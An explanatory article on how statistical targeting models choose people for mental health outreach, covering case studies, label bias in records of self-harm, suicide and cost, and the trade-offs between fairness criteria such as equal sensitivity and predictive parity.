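# Fairness across race, sex and age in models that target mental health outreach

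## How prediction models decide who is offered mental health support

Most people enter mental health care because they asked for it, a doctor referred them, or a crisis put them in hospital. In outreach, a service calls, writes to or visits people who have not asked for support and offers it to them. No service has the staff to contact everyone who might benefit, so it has to choose. Some health systems, veterans' services, talking-therapy clinics and local governments now choose with the help of a targeting model, a statistical model that calculates a score for each person from their records. The people with the highest scores go on the outreach list.

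A model that selects people for mental health outreach makes two kinds of error. It lists some people who would have been fine without a call, and it misses others who go on to have a crisis or abandon their treatment. Fairness across race, sex and age depends largely on how these errors are distributed among groups. This is hard to judge because a model can treat two groups identically by one sensible measure and still find only half as large a share of the people in need in one group as in the other.

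### From a patient's records to a phone call

The mental health trust for Birmingham and Solihull, in England, tried a targeting model in ordinary clinics between November 2018 and May 2019. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

The researchers limited the model to patients with at least two past crisis episodes and more than three months of records, which left 17,122 people. Someone heading for a first crisis could not get on the outreach list, however ill. The usual accuracy figures are calculated only from the patients the model scored, so they do not reflect this exclusion.

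The team then chose the outcome label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. The trust's records logged a crisis event each time a patient urgently needed help, such as an emergency assessment or a hospital admission. Each episode contained 24 of these events on average, and predicting that someone in hospital today will still be there tomorrow is of little use. So the team trained the model to predict only the first event after at least a week without one, and to estimate the risk over the next 28 days, a period that clinicians helped to set.

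The model gave every patient a score between 0 and 1 each week. Software condensed each patient's file into 198 features, including age, diagnosis, the severity of the last crisis and the number of weeks since a referral or a missed appointment. A selection step kept 104 of them. The model used XGBoost, a learning method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

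Every two weeks the system ranked patients by score, from highest to lowest, and each of four community teams received a dashboard with 25 names. The service had capacity for 25, so the 25th patient's score became the cut-off for that fortnight, and nobody had to decide what level of risk warranted a call.

Over six months, clinicians completed 935 reviews of the patients on their lists. They planned a phone call in 43 reviews and a face-to-face contact in 71, together about 12% of the total, and Garriga and colleagues count these as patients the teams would not otherwise have attended to. In 613 reviews the team was already managing the risk, in another 144 someone had been in touch within the past week, and in 65 the clinicians disagreed with the model. A high place on the list therefore seldom led to a new offer of care. This is roughly what a decent risk ranking should produce in a service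 that already monitors its sickest patients, but it means that the number of people a model flags is a poor guide to the number it helps.

The number of people an outreach programme can contact varies widely. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a jail outreach programme in Johnson County, Kansas, with room for 100 people a month out of about 8,000 who are eligible. A list that short focuses on the people with the highest predicted risk and leaves out most of the others. *Development and internal validation of a risk stratification model* simulated this trade-off for outreach to heavy users of psychosocial support among women living with and beyond breast cancer. Contacting the 30% of women with the highest scores reached about 52% of those users, contacting 40% reached 61%, and contacting half reached 73%.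 The first 30% was clearly worth targeting, but the next 20% of women included only about 21% of the users, no better than random selection.

### Two families of model

The Birmingham model belongs to a family of models that predict need or danger. The others differ mainly in the event they predict and the source of their records. The Management and Supervision Tool, which NHS staff use to manage caseloads, estimates the chance that a patient will enter a psychiatric hospital or a community crisis service within 28 days. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*, built it on records from six NHS trusts and took some of its weights from earlier research. Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation*, used Montana's statewide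 exchange of health records to predict psychiatric emergencies among the patients of a single practice. Suicide attempts are the other common target. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of one such model in the behavioral health clinics of three large US health systems, with fewer attempts as the main measure of success.

The second family of models predicts engagement, meaning whether someone will start, attend and stay in care. Shipman and Ushakova (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, used the records of 33,341 patients of one trust in North-West England. NHS Talking Therapies is the English programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression, and their models predicted, among other things, who would leave after the first assessment and who would leave before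 the fourth session. Models of missed appointments are the oldest and most common in this family, though most come from medicine more broadly. *Prediction without intervention* describes fifteen years of them and criticises nearly all of them for stopping at the prediction. Attendance improved when services acted on the score. In three trials of phone calls to patients whom a model had picked out, the median relative risk of a missed appointment was 0.61, so roughly four in ten missed appointments were avoided.

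A false alarm from a need model sends a clinician to someone who is not heading for a crisis, while one from an engagement model leads to outreach to a patient who would have kept attending anyway. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid use disorder, lists unnecessary interventions and misallocated resources as consequences of such false alarms. Misses differ even more, since a need model overlooks an emergency and an engagement model overlooks a patient who quietly stops attending. The two kinds of model may also flag largely different patients, because a very ill patient may attend every session and a mildly ill one may leave after the first.

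### The measures, on one invented service

Suppose a service scores 10,000 people on their risk of a mental health crisis and can contact 600 of them. Group A has 8,000 members, of whom 800 will have a crisis, and group B has 2,000, of whom 400 will. The service contacts the 600 people with the highest scores, using the same threshold for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
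| People scored | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the outcome | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| People flagged | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Flagged people with the outcome | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. *Positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have it. In both A and B, half of the people the service calls were heading for a crisis, so the staff making the calls would notice no difference between the groups. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It is also similar in the two groups, at 240 of 7,200 (3.3%) in A and 60 of 1,600 (3.75%) in B.

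*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 30% in A, where the list includes 240 of the 800 people who will have a crisis, and 15% in B, where the list includes 60 of 400. A person in B who is heading for a crisis is half as likely to get a call as a similar person in A.

Sensitivity equals PPV multiplied by the share of the group that the model flags, divided by the base rate. The model flags 6% of each group with the same PPV, but need is twice as common in B, so it identifies half as large a share of the people in need there. Among people the model doesn't flag, 560 of 7,520 in A (about 7%) have the outcome, compared with 340 of 1,880 in B (18%). A model that ranked B's members as accurately as A's, and whose scores reflected B's higher base rate, would normally have flagged more of them.

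Because there are 600 places for 1,200 people in need, even a perfect model would reach a sensitivity of only 50%. The overall sensitivity of 25% is half of that maximum.

Base rates also explain why published PPVs can look very low. Garriga and colleagues report a sensitivity of 58% at a false positive rate of 15%, with a crisis following in 4% of cases on average. Out of 10,000 scores, 400 precede a crisis. The model flags 232 of those and 1,440 of the other 9,600, so its PPV is about 14%. Death by suicide is far rarer, and *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that the model behind this US veterans' suicide-prevention programme had a PPV of 0.05% for that outcome and missed 98.1% of deaths. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging a model by such numbers alone. They prefer an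 estimated probability to a label of high or low risk, and want the clinical setting to determine the threshold. This is reasonable for outreach, since a low PPV is easier to accept for a friendly phone call than for a hospital admission. But a cheaper intervention would reduce the number of missed deaths only if it let the service contact more people.

Two further measures do not depend on where the list ends. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented service has 1,200 people with the outcome and 8,800 without, which makes 10.56 million such pairs, and the AUC is the share of them that the model ranks correctly. Knowing who is on the list of 600 only narrows the AUC to between about 0.24 and 0.97, because in most pairs both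 people are on the list or both are off it. Two models with the same AUC can also fill the 600 places quite differently, which matters more in practice.

The Birmingham model predicted crises with an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.736 for a simple decision tree built to reflect what doctors there consider. For dropout after assessment, Shipman and Ushakova report an AUC of 0.65. Given one patient who dropped out and one who didn't, their model would rank the two in the wrong order about a third of the time. The two studies used different patients and records, so their results can't show that dropout is generally harder to predict than crisis.

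*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the model gives a thousand people a 20% risk each, about 200 of them should have the outcome. A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated within groups. If the invented model had predicted an average risk of 12% in both A and B, its overall average would have been exactly right, but it would have overstated the risk in A by two percentage points and understated it in B by eight.

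### Groups already differ in who gets care and who stays

If a model makes more errors for some groups than others, it does so in a population whose access to mental health care is already unequal. *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025) reports 2024 results from a yearly household survey by the US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). Among adults with a mental illness in the past year, 57.9% of White adults had received treatment, compared with 44.1% of Hispanic, 38.5% of Black and 32.5% of Asian adults. Among women it was 59.2%, and among men 42.1%. These gaps remained after adjusting for age, education, poverty and region. Treatment rates did not differ significantly by age among adults. The survey excludes people in jail and homeless people outside shelters, whom outreach programmes often try to find.

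In 2025, 40.5% of Black adults with a mental illness were in treatment, still below the 50.9% for all adults with a mental illness, according to Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults*, which transcribes SAMHSA's tables. The small rise from 38.5% is not evidence of progress, because the definition of mental illness was updated to follow a newer diagnostic manual between the two years.

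England has a similar pattern in who gets into treatment. *Access to psychological therapies amongst patients with a mental health diagnosis* followed 110,419 people in south London whose family doctors had recorded a mental disorder between 2008 and 2018. Men, Black African people and Asian people were less likely to reach NHS Talking Therapies.

Some groups are more likely than others to drop out of care once they reach it. *Differences in psychological treatment outcomes by ethnicity and gender* (Arundell, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) examined 98,063 patients referred to eight Talking Therapies services in London between 2008 and 2020. Of the White British patients, 29% dropped out, compared with 32% of everyone else, but dropout varied widely within the second group. Black patients had 34% higher odds of dropping out than White British patients and Asian patients had 29% higher odds,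 while Chinese patients had 20% lower odds. The overall gap was modest and shrank after adjustment. White British patients had 11% lower odds of dropping out than all other patients combined before adjustment, and 4% lower odds after adjustment for the service, symptom severity, deprivation, employment and similar factors. Earlier studies disagree on whether men or women drop out more often, and the question remains unsettled.

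These differences affect how much harm a missed case does. In the invented service, 340 people in B who are heading for a crisis get no call. If members of B seldom seek help, or soon leave when they do, few of the 340 are likely to find help another way. The service misses more people in A, 560, but a larger share of them may already be getting help.

Uneven access can also weaken the model, because it scores people from their records, which come mostly from using services. In Birmingham the AUC was 0.765 for patients with an entry in the past month and 0.617 for those with none for a year or more. A group that uses services less will tend to have sparser records, so a model may rank its members poorly even if its developers made no questionable choices about race, sex or age.

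## Choosing whether the model predicts need, engagement or benefit

Sparse records limit the information a model has about a person. They also distort the outcome it learns to predict, because developers usually take the outcome label from the same records. The choice of label therefore determines much of a model's fairness before training.

A man with severe depression who has missed his last three appointments and does not answer calls from unknown numbers would get a high score from a model of need and a low score from a model of engagement that predicts attendance. A model of benefit predicts how much a contact would help him, so it might score him low for a phone call and high for a visit from a nurse he knows. All three models could be accurate and still put him in very different places on the outreach list.

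### Engagement: one prediction, two opposite uses

A clinic can use a dropout model's scores to offer likely dropouts extra help, such as reminder calls or evening appointments. It can also use them to give scarce therapy places to likely attenders first, so that fewer sessions go unused. The same prediction error harms different people depending on which use the clinic chooses.

| The model's error | If likely dropouts get extra help | If likely attenders get places first |
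|---|---|---|
| It predicts attendance, but the patient drops out | The patient loses help that might have kept them in treatment | The patient gets a place and leaves it early |
| It predicts dropout, but the patient would have attended | The patient gets a call they did not need | The patient waits longer or gets no place |

An auditor of the first clinic should compare how many dropouts the model misses in each group. In the second clinic, the more important comparison is how many people who would have attended are wrongly marked as dropouts. Interpreting a fairness figure for a dropout model requires knowing how the clinic will use the scores.

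Giving priority to patients who are likely to attend can do harm even when the predictions are correct. In the London therapy services described earlier, Black patients were more likely to drop out than White British patients. An accurate model would tend to rank Black patients lower, so the clinic would offer them fewer places. But patients may drop out because the service doesn't suit them, for example because it offers only daytime appointments or has no therapist who speaks their language. Patients ranked lower also have more time to give up while they wait, and if they do, next year's records will seem to confirm the prediction.

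Phone calls prevented many missed appointments in the trials described earlier, so a clinic can reduce the waste from empty appointments without giving anyone lower priority.

Engagement labels exist only for people who reached the service, and they may be the same for a patient who stopped coming because she felt better and one who gave up.

### Benefit: the difference that contact makes

A person's benefit from outreach is their risk of the outcome without contact minus their risk with it. A phone call may help someone at moderate risk much more than someone at very high risk.

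The invented service described earlier calls 600 people, half of whom are heading for a crisis. If a call lowers their average risk from 50% to 48%, the 600 calls prevent 12 crises. If another 600 people have an average risk of 20%, and a call would lower it to 12%, calling them instead would prevent 48 crises. A list ordered by risk would still leave out most of the second group.

Health systems usually avoid estimating benefit directly by assuming that the people with the greatest need will also benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, point out that this assumption turns a difficult causal question into an ordinary prediction task. The assumption may hold for a crisis team that visits daily, but it is less plausible for an outreach letter.

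Checking predictions of benefit requires a trial, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a call. Ordinary records aren't enough, since staff tend to call the people they are most worried about, and those people may do worse than others even if the calls help. The trial also has to be large. If group B makes up a fifth of participants, as it does in the invented service, and outcomes vary about equally in both groups, measuring the difference between the effects in A and B takes just over six times as many participants as measuring the overall effect with the same precision. A later section covers trials of whether outreach works at all.

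Targeting by benefit can also exclude people. If a service makes its calls only in English, people who speak little English will benefit less, and a benefit model will correctly rank them low, though their low score is due to the call as much as to the person. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Significantly more patients took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. A service that finds little benefit in one group should therefore try a different kind of contact before it drops the group from the list.

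A benefit model still needs an outcome label, and outreach can affect that label. A call that brings someone into care may lead a clinician to record self-harm that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A helpful programme could then appear to increase self-harm.

### How a cost label hid illness among Black patients

The best-known case of a label that disadvantaged one group comes from general medicine. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one product's scores and the medical records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and it automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile.

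At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure at the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

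The developers trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why the health system spent less on them, including poverty, distrust and the way clinicians treated them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and an auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

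The team then trained three new models on the same data, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
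| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became somewhat less accurate on spending and somewhat more accurate on illness, so the choice depends on what the programme is for.

Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors could decide whom to enrol, and 19.2% of those they enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 29.2% if the patients with the worst predicted health had been selected. A mental health service should not assume that clinicians who check a list will find the people missing from it.

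When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a new statistical method.

That success may be harder to repeat in mental health. The researchers could use blood pressure and blood sugar to measure illness without relying on a doctor's diagnosis, but no blood test exists for suicidal thoughts. Their preferred label, a count of chronic conditions, does rely on diagnoses, so it would leave out undiagnosed illness and some bias could remain.

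### From missing cases to a misleading audit

*Label bias* is error that arises when the recorded outcome captures the true condition less completely in one group than in another. In mental health, a case becomes a label only if the person reaches a service, a clinician recognises the problem, and someone enters it in the field the developers use.

If illness goes unrecorded more often in one group, the training data label many ill members of that group as healthy. The model then associates their characteristics with low risk and gives low scores to similar people. When evaluators compare the scores with labels from the same records, the ill people whom the model overlooked do not count as misses.

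*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately created this error by relabelling a share of the positive cases in the disadvantaged group's training data as negative. This had a large effect on the model's sensitivity for that group in every dataset they tried, while the effect on the other group varied. Real services have no unaltered copy of the labels to compare with.

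Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 members, and 100 people in each need support. The records show 80 of those in C and 40 of those in D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People in need | 100 | 100 |
| People in need whom the records show | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded cases the model flags | 40 | 20 |
| Unrecorded cases the model flags | 0 | 0 |
| Measured sensitivity | 40 of 80 = 50% | 20 of 40 = 50% |
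| True sensitivity | 40 of 100 = 40% | 20 of 100 = 20% |

An audit of the records would find equal sensitivity in C and D, although a person in need in D is half as likely to get a call as one in C. It would also find need in 4% of D and 8% of C, which could seem to justify a shorter list for D.

True sensitivity depends on how many unrecorded cases the model flags. It equals the share of need that is recorded times the sensitivity for recorded cases, plus the share that is unrecorded times the fraction of unrecorded cases flagged. If the model flagged half of the unrecorded cases, as it does for recorded ones, true sensitivity would be 50% in both groups and the audit would be right. If it flagged a quarter, true sensitivity would be 45% in C and 35% in D. The table assumes the worst case, in which the model flags no unrecorded cases. This is most likely when people without a recorded case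 also have few other entries for the model to use.

Audits produce a different error when the model flags cases that the records miss. If the model correctly flagged 15 of the 60 people in D whose cases were unrecorded, an audit would count them as false alarms and understate D's PPV.

An equal undercount would distort the comparison less. If the records showed 80 cases in both groups and everything else stayed the same, both true sensitivities would be 40%. So for fairness, the size of an undercount matters less than whether it differs between groups.

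### Self-harm, suicide and treatment as labels

Self-harm is a common label for need models, and developers usually identify it from diagnosis codes. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much self-harm those codes miss in the US Veterans Health Administration. Of the 1,329,120 veterans in the sample, 24,625 (1.85%) had a code for self-harm at any time.

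The researchers trained a model to recognise veterans who resembled those with a self-harm code, then chose 97 veterans without one, spread across the range of predicted probabilities. Four reviewers searched the veterans' charts, with a psychiatrist helping to judge the evidence, and found self-harm in the notes of 39. After adjusting the model to match this result, the team estimated that codes capture 23.4% of the self-harm that appears in either codes or notes (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

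The estimated share of self-harm cases that the codes capture depends heavily on which cases are assumed to go uncoded. If veterans with codes were a random sample of all those who had harmed themselves, the codes would capture about 53% of cases. When the team allowed the chance of a code to vary with a person's characteristics, the figure fell to about 18% before the chart review. The second assumption is much more realistic, since a severe overdose is more likely to get a code than a minor cut, but it also allows the share of cases captured to differ between groups.

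Suicidal behaviour can go uncoded for several reasons. Coding rules require staff to record whether an injury was intentional, and coders often class it as accidental when the notes are unclear. The VHA receives funding per enrolled veteran, not per service, so staff have less reason to code everything. It also tracks suicidal behaviour through standard note templates, so clinicians may know about an event that a model trained on codes treats as absent.

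Kumar and colleagues do not estimate undercoding by race, sex or age. In their data, veterans aged 60 or over made up 3.3% of those with a self-harm code and 24.3% of those without one. Older veterans may harm themselves less, or staff may code their self-harm less often. In either case, a model trained on the codes would give them lower scores.

The VHA figure counts only recorded events. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* notes that many people in England harm themselves without seeking treatment, and CalMatters' *More girls are harming themselves. Only some show up in the ER* (2026) reports the same problem among girls. Even for self-harm that does reach hospitals, official English statistics show fewer cases than researchers count from the same clinical information.

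A death is recorded as suicide only if a coroner or medical examiner decides that it was. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths between 2003 and 2005 that officials had recorded as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. After adjustment, the odds of an undetermined ruling instead of suicide were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. They were about half as high for people aged 55 and over as for those aged 15 to 34. Some undetermined deaths are accidents, so these ratios indicate where misclassification is likely but don't measure it directly. *Intersecting harms* attributes misclassification partly to stigma, families' reluctance to report self-inflicted harm, and differences in how officials investigate.

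Whether a death is ruled a suicide depends even more on the method. In *Discerning suicide in drug intoxication deaths*, which used data from 17 US states, the odds of a suicide ruling were 41 times as high for deaths by gunshot or hanging as for drug deaths. The odds were 2.4 times as high when an earlier attempt was documented. Groups that get less mental health care are likely to have fewer documented attempts, and the same lack of records that makes a model score them poorly may make their suicides harder to recognise.

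Some developers predict the use of care instead of rare events, as in the breast cancer study described earlier. This has the same problem as predicting medical costs. If a model trained to predict treatment flagged half of the treated people in each group and none of the untreated, it would reach 29% of White adults and 19% of Black adults with a mental illness, based on treatment rates in the 2024 US survey.

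Diagnoses have the same weakness. *Suicide typologies among Medicaid beneficiaries, North Carolina 2014–2017* divides people who died by suicide while on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, into two classes, one likely to have had a behavioural health diagnosis and one not. Black people were more likely to be in the second class. More than 70% of those who died had contact with the health system in their last 90 days, so outreach that did not depend on a diagnosis could have reached many of them.

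A label can also count too much. A jail booking, for example, partly measures how closely the police watch a neighbourhood.

### A firearm-specific model and a general one

Two reasonable labels for the same risk can also produce different results across groups. *Predicting Suicides among US Army Soldiers after Leaving Active Service* (Kennedy, Kearns and colleagues) reports that the suicide rate of US service members rises sharply after they return to civilian life. Most veterans who die by suicide use a gun, and some prevention measures are specific to guns. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (Houtsma, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared models trained on firearm suicide with a model trained on suicide by any method. It used data on 800,579 Army veterans and tested how well each approach predicted firearm suicide up to ten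 years after discharge.

The firearm-specific approach and the general model performed almost equally well overall, with AUCs of 0.710 and 0.708. The general model did better at the highest threshold, where the list is shortest, and the firearm-specific approach did better at lower thresholds. The firearm-specific approach was also the fairest by sex and by race and ethnicity at every threshold. A programme with room for very few veterans would therefore have to give up some accuracy for fairness, but a larger one could get both by using the firearm-specific approach.

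The general label combines suicide methods that are common in different groups, which may explain part of this result. Palo Alto University's *Risk factors for firearm suicide and non-firearm suicide* summarises research on civilians in which male sex, non-Hispanic White ethnicity, older age and marriage were associated with suicide by firearm rather than by other methods. Firearm deaths are also much more likely than overdoses to be ruled suicides, so the firearm label is probably more complete.

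The comparison does not show that the firearm-specific approach is fairer for suicide prevention in general. The test does not count overdose deaths, so a model could miss every woman who dies this way without any loss of measured fairness. A programme that offers safe gun storage can reasonably use the firearm label, but one that offers general support needs to check how well the model finds people at risk of suicide by any method.

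### Detecting label bias, and the limits of the records

The most direct check is to compare a second measure of need across groups at the same model score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic illness and blood tests. A mental health service could give the same symptom questionnaire to a sample of people from each group, including people with low model scores. If one group reports worse symptoms than another at the same score, the model is probably underestimating that group's need. The service must also check that the questionnaire works equally well in every group.

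Auditors can also read the notes of people without the label, though Kumar and colleagues' reviewers took between 25 minutes and two hours per chart. Their estimate implies that about 6% of veterans without a code have self-harm in their notes, so 100 randomly chosen charts would contain only about six cases, too few to compare groups. Choosing charts across the range of predicted probabilities finds more cases, but an auditor must then weight the results to represent everyone and needs enough charts from each group. Reviewers can also miss evidence, as at least one of the four did in 11 of the 39 charts with self-harm.

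*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes combining a small checked sample with the much larger set of unchecked records to estimate differences between groups more precisely than the checked cases alone allow. Working without a checked sample is harder. According to *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), earlier corrections for errors that vary with personal characteristics generally needed checked cases, known error rates or strong assumptions, such as that the records contain no false positives.

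Written accounts of deaths can also help identify likely suicides. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a review, describes a 2022 analysis by Nusrat Rahman and colleagues of such accounts from 37 US states. When the researchers modelled the accounts separately by race, software became much better at identifying likely suicides among Black people's undetermined deaths, and its performance was comparable to that for White people.

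None of these checks can find a case that was never recorded. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that chart review cannot confirm self-harm that is missing from both the codes and the notes. In the worked example, the records would show 40 cases in D whether 40 people needed support and staff recorded all of them, or 100 did and staff recorded only 40. A more accurate model, a larger dataset or a more careful audit of the same files would not reveal which had happened.

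Telling them apart requires information from outside the records, such as a household survey or direct contact with people the model did not select. The hypothetical service could set aside 30 of its 600 places for people drawn at random from those below the threshold. About 10% of them would be heading for a crisis, so the 30 calls would reach about three such people, whereas 30 average places on the list reach 15. The service could learn little about either group from three cases, so it would have to repeat this over many rounds. Some of the people it called would still not disclose that they needed help.

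## Which fairness criterion suits outreach

A service with a trustworthy outcome label still has to decide what counts as treating two groups fairly. The invented service's list looks fair by PPV, which is the same in both groups, but not by sensitivity, which is twice as high in A as in B. Researchers have defined these competing ideas of fairness mathematically and proved that no realistic model can satisfy all of them when need differs between groups. A service therefore has to choose, and the right choice depends mostly on what happens to people after the model flags them.

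### Six criteria

In the formulas below, P(x | y) is the probability of x among people for whom y is true. "Flag" means the person's score is above the threshold, and "outcome" means the person has the event the model predicts.

- *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B). The model flags the same share of each group, whatever the level of need.
- *Equal opportunity*: P(flag | outcome, A) = P(flag | outcome, B). Sensitivity is the same in each group.
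- *Predictive equality*: P(flag | no outcome, A) = P(flag | no outcome, B). The false positive rate is the same in each group.
- *Equalized odds*: equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold.
- *Predictive parity*: P(outcome | flag, A) = P(outcome | flag, B). PPV is the same in each group.
- *Calibration within groups*: P(outcome | score s, A) = P(outcome | score s, B) = s, for every score s. Predicted risks match observed rates in each group.

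The invented service meets some of these criteria and fails others.

| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (share flagged) | 6% | 6% | Yes |
| Equal opportunity (sensitivity) | 30% | 15% | No |
| Predictive equality (false positive rate) | 3.33% | 3.75% | Nearly |
| Equalized odds (both of the rates above) | 30% and 3.33% | 15% and 3.75% | No |
| Predictive parity (PPV) | 50% | 50% | Yes |
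| Calibration within groups | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Unknown |

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but a calibrated model can still lack predictive parity. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in groups A and B and the threshold is 30%. If the flagged people in A mostly have risks near 70% and those in B have risks near 35%, PPV will be about 70% in A and 35% in B.

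The meaning of "equal opportunity" also depends on which outcome is coded as positive, so anyone comparing papers needs to check the coding. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the term with a lending example in which the outcome is repaying the loan. In criminal justice the outcome is usually a new offence, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same criterion as equality of false positive rates. For outreach, where the outcome is the need for help, equal opportunity means equal sensitivity.

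### Why the criteria conflict

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. The number with the outcome is p × N, and the model correctly flags that number times its sensitivity. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, because PPV is the correct share of all flags. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, or FPR:

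FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that the criteria conflict. In the invented service, it gives false positive rates of 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.30 = 3.33% for A and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.15 = 3.75% for B, the same as counting people directly.

The base rate enters the equation as p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 in A and 1/4 in B. If PPV and sensitivity were the same in both groups, the false positive rate in B would therefore be 2.25 times the rate in A. The false positive rates are close in the invented service only because the model misses so many people in B.

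Suppose the service redrew its list to reach 25% of the people heading for a crisis in each group, and half of the people flagged in each group still had the outcome. It would flag 400 people in A and 200 in B, filling all 600 places. Equal opportunity and predictive parity would hold. The false positive rates would be 2.8% in A and 6.25% in B, and the model would flag 5% of A and 10% of B, so predictive equality and demographic parity would both fail. If the service also required a false positive rate of 2.8% in B, PPV in B would have to rise to about 69%, and predictive parity would fail instead. This redrawn list, called the balanced list from here on, is useful for testing the arguments below.

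The conflict came to light in a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score had predictive parity, and both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with equal PPV and equal sensitivity for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

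Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered calibration within groups together with two balance conditions: people with the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people without it. A short calculation shows the problem. If the scores in a group are calibrated, they average out to the base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

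x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). In the invented service, if people heading for a crisis had an average score of 40% in both groups, the others would have to average 6.7% in A and 15% in B. The result holds however the scores are produced, so the same conflict arises when clinicians estimate risk by judgement.

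How much this matters in practice depends on how large a gap between groups a service will tolerate. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) found 3,640 models that could meet several criteria at once when no gap was allowed, and 199,314 when gaps of up to 10 percentage points were allowed. With a permitted gap of 5 points, many models could meet the criteria as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

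That is encouraging, but a tolerance in percentage points is too loose for outreach, where false positive rates are small. The balanced list's false positive rates differ by about 3.5 points, so it would pass a 5-point test, even though people in B who don't need a call are more than twice as likely to get one. Sensitivity has the same problem when a list is short, since a model that reached 4% of the people in need in one group and none in the other would also pass. Ratios are a better guide at these low rates.

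### The case for equal sensitivity when help is scarce

Hardt and colleagues argue that, in lending, people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group. Likewise, in outreach, people heading for a crisis should have the same chance of a call in every group. People who are not heading for a crisis may get calls at different rates across groups, but in a voluntary programme the burden on them is a phone call they can decline.

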